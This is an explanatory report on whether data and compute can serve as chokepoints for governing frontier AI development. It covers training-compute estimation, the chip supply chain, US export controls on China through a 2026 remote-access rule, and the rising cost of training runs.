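# Data and Compute as Chokepoints for Governing Frontier AI Development

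## What makes an input a chokepoint

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Building one takes three technical inputs, which are data, algorithms, and computing power (compute), as well as skilled people to combine them. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that users of an input must pass through and that few parties control. If one of these inputs has a chokepoint, whoever controls it may be able to learn who is building frontier models, attach conditions to the supply, and perhaps keep builders few enough to agree on restraint.

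Most work on chokepoints concerns compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that chips are better suited to control than any other input. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, asked whether data could also be used to govern frontier AI, and gave several reasons why it is harder to control.

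### How developers build a model

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model, split into tokens that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model predicts each next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions or working through long problems.

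Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model on its own attempts. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes the method behind R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model answers the same question several times, a grader scores the answers, and the software adjusts the parameters to make answers that scored better than the rest more likely. The parameters stay fixed when the model is used after release, which is called inference. Compute still matters at this stage because a model often does better when it writes out more reasoning before it answers.

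Developers use compute to train models on data. Algorithms determine how much capability a given amount of data and compute yields, so a better algorithm can reduce the amount needed.

Few developers publish how much compute each stage of development uses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports these figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training the larger model's base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Turning that base into a reasoning model took about 97,000 more, and 87% of the energy in this later phase went into generating attempted answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. Experiments and failed runs account for 82% of the project's GPU-hours, so counting only the final runs misses most of the compute.

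Other developers use a much larger share of their compute on the later stages of training. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), an announcement by the coding software company Cursor, training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining itself. This is the company's own claim, made without figures, but it fits a wider trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining and from more compute at the time of use, though larger pretraining runs continue to help.

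RL does not replace pretraining, however. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between the two and found that RL did little for a weakly pretrained model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Frontier models are far larger, so these percentages will not carry over, but RL probably still depends on a strong starting point.

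### Counting the operations

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most of the field still uses:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about 4 more.

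A worked case comes from the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The guidelines also include a calculation based on hardware use. A different model, with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s (a data-centre chip from Nvidia) and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 490 trillion operations per chip per second. The two methods matter for oversight because they rely on different records. The developer knows N and D, while the owner of the data centre knows which chips were used and for how many hours.

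*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as a rough model for dense networks, which use all their parameters on every token. For networks that activate only some of their parameters, N must count only the active ones. RL compute must also be counted separately, since generating each token takes about 2N operations before any learning takes place, and attempts that teach the model nothing still use compute.

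The formula also links the two inputs, because a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens within a fixed budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a growing budget should go mostly into larger models, with data growing only as C to the power 0.27. A hundredfold increase in compute would then call for about 3.5 times as much data, and data would hardly ever run short. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) summarises the later Chinchilla study, which trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so the same increase in compute calls for ten times the data. Much of the later worry about a shortage of text stems from that correction.

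### Compute as an object of control

Sastry and colleagues say compute has four properties that the other inputs lack or have to a lesser degree. They rated the inputs and the finished model on these properties by judgement, not measurement.

| Property | Compute | Data | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
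| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because large training runs need thousands of chips in one place, along with power lines and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Clusters have since grown much larger. Cursor describes Colossus 2, on which it is training a model with the developer SpaceXAI, as equal to a million H100s. A regulator can look for such sites in satellite images, building permits and electricity contracts. It is harder to tell what runs inside them, because many data centres do mostly ordinary computing. An owner could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

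Chips are excludable, meaning that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting its power. They are also rival goods, meaning that one user's time on a chip is time nobody else can have. Together, these properties let a regulator withhold compute from a developer or set conditions on access. An owner who discovers hackers stealing computing time can cut off their access, but can't do the same to someone who has stolen a file.

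Chips can also be counted, and their speed, memory and connections have published specifications. Regulators can therefore set numerical thresholds, such as a legal duty that applies above a certain amount of training compute, and check whether a given cluster could have carried out a given training run. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is what regulators care about, and it becomes a less accurate one as algorithms improve.

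Finally, the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated, with one company or a handful doing nearly all the work at several steps. A government can therefore act through a few firms, and a developer they refuse will have no other supplier for years because new ones take that long to build. Sastry and colleagues note that this concentration could change.

They sort the uses of these properties into three categories. Visibility is knowing who develops and runs advanced AI, and it relies on detecting and counting the input. Allocation is steering compute towards some projects and away from others. Enforcement is responding to rule violations, for instance by cutting off the violator's supply. Allocation and enforcement both depend on the power to exclude.

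### Data as an object of control

Data is a worse chokepoint than compute by nearly every criterion. Hausenloy and colleagues start from the fact that data is non-rival, which means one developer's use of a text leaves it intact for everyone else. A regulator therefore cannot ration data as it could ration chips, because licensing one developer takes nothing away from another. Data is often non-excludable as well, especially once someone has put it online. Copies cost almost nothing and do not wear out, so no authority can recall a dataset after a leak. A dataset also fits on hard drives, so there is no conspicuous building to inspect, and an inspector depends largely on what the developer chooses or has to disclose.

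How far owners can exclude others from data depends on its type. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes a company's internal data as excludable, AI training collections as variable, and a trained model's parameters as excludable until they leak. The OECD's *Rethinking AI data* describes websites using technical and contractual barriers against automated copying, and much valuable material that never leaves private servers. Owners' control is therefore strongest before the first release. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) reviews economic research on the consequences for trade: firms have reason to hoard data for fear of helping rivals, and early buyers value data less when the seller cannot guarantee exclusivity.

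Developers can also use models to generate data. Hausenloy and colleagues did not consider this synthetic data a viable substitute for human-made data at the time of writing, but they saw that it could eventually let a developer bypass outside suppliers and work undetected. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that it may also weaken control through compute. But generating synthetic data takes chips, so in this respect a shortage of data increases demand for compute. According to Morrison and colleagues, the Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, on a slower type of chip than the one used for training.

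High-quality public text is finite, and Hausenloy and colleagues argue that, despite these difficulties, its scarcity creates "natural control points". Their supporting claim that data needs grow about linearly with compute is too strong, since the Chinchilla result has them growing with the square root of compute. The larger gap in the argument is that scarce data becomes a control point only where somebody holds it and can refuse to hand it over. If anyone can copy the remaining text, the shortage slows every developer but doesn't help identify any of them.

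### Makers, owners, renters and builders

Different parties can control the same input. For compute, some companies design and manufacture chips, and others own them in data centres. Sastry and colleagues observe that Meta, Google and Amazon are large enough to own their compute, while most other AI developers rent it from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google outside China. A regulator who asks a chip manufacturer for its customer list will therefore mostly get the names of cloud providers, rather than the developers who use the chips. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracing compute from chip-making equipment through production and shipment to the end user.

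A register of pretraining runs would miss a company that builds on a model another company pretrained. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot had published for anyone to use. Cursor says that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL.

Data has a similar supply chain. People and organisations produce it, aggregators such as Common Crawl collect it, vendors sell or license it, and developers train on it. A cloud customer loses access to the computing power when the contract ends, but a developer whose data licence ends may still have a copy of the data, and a model trained on it retains what it learned.

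### The argument as a chain

Put together, the case for governing frontier AI through a chokepoint consists of five claims:

1. The input is necessary. Nobody can reach the capabilities that matter without a large amount of it.
2. Few parties control its supply.
3. Control of the supply identifies the developers.
4. The number of developers stays small.
5. A small number makes restraint easier, whether that means shared safety rules, slower development or a halt.

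A reporting duty or a licence depends only on claims 1 to 3, because a regulator who can find the developers can set conditions for fifty of them as well as for five, though at greater expense. An agreement to hold back depends on all five claims, any one of which can be false even if the others are true.

Large amounts of compute may not be necessary to build a dangerous system. Even if a handful of companies trained all the largest models, agreed fully with one another, and regulators watched them, the dangerous system could be a small one trained on specialised biological data. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses of compute could pose major risks and need other remedies. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) goes further and calls the idea that the most compute-intensive models drive AI risk "outdated". This objection is strongest for narrow dangers, such as a single type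 of weapon, and weaker for worries about broad capability, where large amounts of compute have mattered most.

An input can be necessary even if no small group controls it. Every training run needs electricity, for example, but a great many producers sell it. If as many companies made chips, a frontier cluster would still be huge, visible and too expensive for most developers, but no single supplier could stop a developer by refusing to sell to it.

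Even when an input has few suppliers, identification fails if they cannot tell what their customers do with it. Chip buyers rent chips to other users, and the same chips can both train models and run finished ones. Sastry and colleagues estimated that most AI compute goes to running finished models, so even a very large customer may not be training any.

A complete list of developers can also go out of date. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, governments can fund national projects, and model parameters can leak. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that the ability to develop AI will spread quickly to smaller actors that the state will struggle to detect. For that reason, it limits its proposal to frontier AI.

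Whether having fewer developers leads to restraint depends on their incentives, not on compute or data. Having fewer developers makes negotiations shorter and cheating easier to notice, but it does not give any of them a reason to slow down. Three companies that know each other's plans and budgets may race harder than thirty would, because each has a real chance of coming first.

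## The chip supply chain and what export controls have done

An AI chip passes through several industries before it reaches a data centre, and a different company leads each one. Some of these companies could halt production of new AI chips by refusing to sell, while others have rivals that would make the sales instead. Since 2022 the United States has used the parts of the supply chain dominated by the fewest companies to keep advanced chips from China. These export controls are the main real-world test so far of whether compute works as a chokepoint.

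### From lithography machine to server

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, sell only machines that use longer wavelengths. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government has not given it a licence. But if ASML stopped selling machines, the full effect would take years, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they own as long as they could get parts and servicing.

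TSMC, a Taiwanese company, could stop the supply of new AI chips more quickly than any other company in the supply chain. It fabricates nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, and does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC had about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and industry estimates put its share of the most advanced chips at about 90%. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but moving a design to one of them can take a year or more because engineers must redo much of the work.

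High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a separate product from the processor, is a stack of memory chips that delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share at about 60% in mid-2025. Losing any one of the three would cause a shortage, but stopping production altogether would require both the South Korean and US governments to act.

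Among chip designers, Nvidia is usually estimated to have 80% or more of the AI chip market by revenue. Its share of AI computing power is lower, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. If Nvidia refused to sell, most developers would be severely affected, but Google could keep training its models on its own chips.

Server makers are the easiest companies in the supply chain to replace. Foxconn, also Taiwanese, claims about 40% of the market for AI servers, but Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro do similar work, so a customer turned away by one could go to another. They are still useful to a regulator because they know where the finished machines go.

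Controls on fabrication or lithography can therefore stop every later stage of the supply chain, and controls on memory can do so if two governments cooperate. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix are foreign companies, so the United States relies on foreign direct product rules, which apply US export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to an outline in the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made AI chip covered by these rules remains covered after it is built into a foreign server. The United States also depends on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which have adopted their own controls on chipmaking machines.

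### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and their use in supercomputers and chip factories, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 limits were based on both a chip's computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that it could legally sell to China.

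BIS closed that opening in October 2023 by dropping connection speed from the test. It also began to require licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were. BIS restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which confirms that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence too.

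In December 2024, BIS added eight entries to the list of controlled goods and revised eight others, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment and related software, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. A ban on finished chips leaves China free to make its own, so these measures restricted the memory and machines it would need.

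The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement that sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured, and limits on how many chips some data-centre operators could place in each country. The rule would have rationed compute across most of the world, which is what Sastry and colleagues mean by allocation.

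Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Just before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether rationing chips by country works, though it does show how quickly a government can drop a control when its own exporters and allies object.

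At the same time, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider anywhere in the world could be a sign of a forbidden military or weapons use if the provider trains models for Chinese companies. The warning did not clearly forbid Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

The administration then loosened the controls on sales to China itself. On 8 December 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. On 13 January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would review license applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

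The policy applies to chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power, and below 6,500 gigabytes per second in memory bandwidth. Its conditions include testing, customer checks and a cap on volume at 50% of the product's US sales (BIS, 2026). Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, about 44% of the newer B200's roughly 36,000. China can thus apply for chips one generation behind the best. The cap rises with US sales, so it sets no fixed limit on how much compute China can buy.

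### Why BIS turned to rented chips

Under the 2023 controls, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips without a licence, but they could apparently rent them in data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the top ten importers of advanced US chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years. He also named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud providers. Some of the Malaysian capacity belongs to American companies and serves other customers, so the total is only a rough guide to how much Chinese companies rent.

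BIS answered with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) lists it as document 2026-23529 in the Federal Register of 19 November, the day it took effect. An interim final rule binds companies before the public has commented on it, and the comment period for this one runs until 19 January 2027.

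BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

### The trigger of 12 million TPP

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the total processing performance of all the chips concerned. The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as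 Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. Knowledge in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

TPP multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives its TPP of 15,832. National Law Review worked out how much hardware exceeds the trigger:

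| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

To see what a developer could train with this much compute, divide by the bit length:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

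Training runs never reach the theoretical peak. If the chips do 40% of the operations they could, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) yields:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold some laws use to identify frontier models, would take about 10.6 years. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time, because the chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Nobody could train a 2026 frontier model from scratch with compute below the trigger.

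The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining, or roughly 127 days of work at the trigger level. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 export limits. BIS has thus set the trigger near the amount of compute used to train one of China's best models of 2024.

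WilmerHale's lawyers call the threshold "notably low". The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. However, the two figures measure different things, since the Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to a customer and the new rule counts the computing power that restricted companies can use at one time. A company that stays below the limit can use its chips all year, whether to train models or to run finished ones.

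The low threshold also affects how the rule can be enforced. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, so 758 of them would draw just under one megawatt before cooling. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. No one can pick out a one-megawatt customer inside a large data centre from a satellite image, so enforcement depends on contracts and customer records.

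### Linked data centres and customer checks

The 12 million TPP can come from one data centre or several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough. This definition fits training well, because sites sharing a training run must constantly exchange data, but it fits less well when a company runs separate copies of a finished model in unconnected places.

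The summaries of the rule leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. National Law Review's outline refers to access for "a company" from a restricted country, while WilmerHale's summary refers to such companies in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s in the same data centre, they would exceed the limit if BIS counted them together, but not if it counted them separately.

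Sellers of chips and servers must do most of the checking. A seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, which must cover direct and indirect ownership, and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore gain no legal advantage by not asking whether a data centre's customers are Chinese.

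The checks also cover customers from other countries who train models for a restricted company or provide models to one, according to a BIS passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that existing contracts may give data centres no right to demand the information needed to check this. Finding out who rents a chip is easier than finding out whom the renter works for, and customer-check schemes for cloud providers generally face the same difficulty.

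BIS is now trying to control how people use a chip for as long as it runs, whereas export controls normally apply at the border. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this condition, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

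Data centres that served restricted companies above the limit before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue doing so without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS has not identified which prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat may still be effective, because a data centre that loses access to new American chips will soon fall behind its competitors. Shipments on their way when the rule was published have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

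### Five more countries, and chips from foreign factories

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received the chips, where they went, how many there were and their TPP. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, but most other law firms name only the five countries.

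These monthly reports may be one of the rule's more useful results for locating compute, because they record chips by owner and final destination, which manufacturers' customer lists often do not. Malaysia may provide more information. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

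Another part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips. They have fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer comes from a listed country or one of the five added ones, and some transfers now need a licence wherever the chips are going. The rule also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption.

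### What the rule leaves open

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. As written, it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas. The rule also exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products or videos for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify for the exemption.

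A licence requirement is also weaker than a ban. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it grants. BIS is willing to consider licences for H200 sales to companies in China. If it approved those sales freely but refused licences for data centres abroad, Chinese companies would have a reason to keep their chips in China, where American authorities can see less of what they do.

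The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 control already covered cases in which a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that violated the control to report themselves. A National Law Review article calls that position retroactive, and it will surprise companies that relied on the earlier advice.

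The old control, as BIS now interprets it, and the new one cover different arrangements. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company exceeds the new limit but is far below the old control's 50% threshold. One with 600 H100s that rents 400 to the same company exceeds the 50% threshold but not the new limit.

These controls apply to developers based on their nationality. A Chinese developer needs a licence for 758 chips even if its practices are careful, while an American developer can rent a million without meeting any safety condition. The rule gives the US government a way to find certain customers and cut them off. The government could in principle use it to enforce other conditions, but has not done so here.

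### How much compute China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of large AI clusters and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their clusters. It also counts clusters by location, so one in Malaysia that works for a Chinese company does not add to China's share. The gap is large enough that the United States would still lead even if the estimates were off by a good deal, but export controls explain only part of it, because American companies also spend far more on data centres.

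Some chips reach China despite the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips did so in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little can be observed directly. Even the middle estimate would have added substantially to China's supply, though American companies bought far more chips that year.

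The best-known case of suspected chip diversion is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company with Chinese origins that became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and a suspicion that some of the chips went to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of this. The case drew new attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after press reports linked him to a Megaspeed associate, though neither the reports nor his resignation proves that chips were diverted.

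This case involves two accusations that are easy to confuse: moving controlled chips to China without a licence, and renting them to Chinese customers from a data centre in South-East Asia. Moving them has been illegal throughout, but many companies thought renting them out this way was lawful until BIS announced its reading of the 2023 control. The customer checks in the new rule would require Nvidia to find out who owned a company like Megaspeed, and who used its chips, before selling it more.

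Some claim that Chinese developers have also trained on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and that the January 2026 policy does not cover. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using Blackwells, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells in China. The official's claim deserves some weight because the government has intelligence that journalists lack, but the government published no evidence. Training on Blackwells in a data centre outside China would raise a different export-control question, and outsiders cannot tell from the finished model alone where the chips were.

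### Chinese production

China's leading AI chips come from Huawei. The Chinese company SMIC fabricates them without EUV machines by using older lithography and exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been Ascend 910Cs, each with roughly four-fifths of an H100's computing power, the total would have equalled about 160,000 H100s. Cursor gives a figure of a million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2, a single American data centre.

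Output has probably grown since. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which suggests that Kessler's ceiling was too low. Some of Huawei's earlier chips contained processors from TSMC, which had made them for a customer that turned out to be acting for Huawei. Huawei's output figures therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make alone. The supply of HBM also limits output, because Chinese memory makers are behind the three foreign suppliers and the December 2024 controls restrict imports.

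Market share in China has shifted much faster than chip production. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an interest in making the controls look damaging, and such a figure leaves out rented and diverted chips. Still, Chinese chip designers now have a large home market where their strongest competitor can hardly sell.

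### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls can point to the difference in the number of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His statement is unusually good evidence because he had no reason to flatter American policy. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, even if it trains one excellent model. How close Chinese models have come to American ones is a separate matter, because developers can also catch up through better algorithms or by learning from other companies' models.

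Critics reply that the controls have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and customers to pay for it. Before 2022, Chinese companies that wanted AI chips bought them from Nvidia, and Huawei struggled to sell its inferior chips. Revenue from those chips now helps pay for new designs, and their wider use gives engineers a reason to write software for them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV lithography machine, which had not yet produced working chips. If the project succeeds, the United States and its allies will lose their exclusive control of EUV lithography, the step in chipmaking that is hardest to replace.

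However, China wanted self-sufficiency well before the controls. Its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 aimed to replace most imported chips, and China would probably have kept subsidising its chipmakers even if Nvidia had kept selling to it. The controls may have sped up an effort already under way, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them.

The criticism also applies more to some controls than to others. A ban on finished chips creates demand for Huawei's products. Controls on lithography machines and HBM make those products harder to manufacture, so they slow the industry that the chip ban encourages. Selling H200s to China takes customers from Huawei, but it immediately adds to China's compute. Whether the sales are worthwhile depends on how soon that compute will matter. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI within a few years should care most about how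 many chips China has now, while someone who expects it in the late 2030s should worry more about a Chinese supply chain that no foreign government can interrupt.

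## What frontier training costs and how many developers can pay

Companies that can legally buy advanced chips must still be able to afford them. If the cost of training a frontier model keeps rising, it could limit the number of developers even without regulation, which would support the fourth claim in the case for chokepoints. Costs have risen steeply, but whether this has reduced the number of developers depends heavily on who counts as a developer.

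### The cost of a single training run

A developer that buys chips for a training run still owns them when the run ends, so charging their full price to that run would exaggerate its cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, counted only the value that the hardware lost during the run, which is called the amortised cost:

Amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

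The value per chip includes a share of the server and network around it, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value, assuming a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. For example, 25,000 chips worth $40,000 each cost $1 billion to buy, but a 100-day training run uses up only about $88 million of their value.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had an amortised cost of $40 million including energy. The hardware cost about $800 million to acquire. A company with other uses for its chips can plan around the amortised cost, but a newcomer that can't rent enough chips has to raise the money to buy them.

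Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs by multiplying chip-hours by the cloud rental price. The results were about twice as high on average, probably because large developers own their chips or negotiate private discounts.

Developers also pay for staff and for the experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning around the final run. The same study included these costs for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It assumed that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, which raised GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to about $90 million. The multiple can be higher. It was above five in the Olmo 3 project, where experiments and failed runs took 82% of GPU-hours. For the four models, staff costs, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total, hardware 47 to 64%, and energy 2 to 6%.

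The staff figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed in each model's research paper and had to guess how much of their time those people spent on the model. The estimate also leaves out the cost of data and data-centre buildings.

One study examined 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. It found that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

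Their data end in 2023, but rental prices allow a rough update. An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses a price of about $1.95 an hour for the chips that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rented in 2024. At that price:

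7.0 × 10⁷ hours × $1.95 ≈ $137 million

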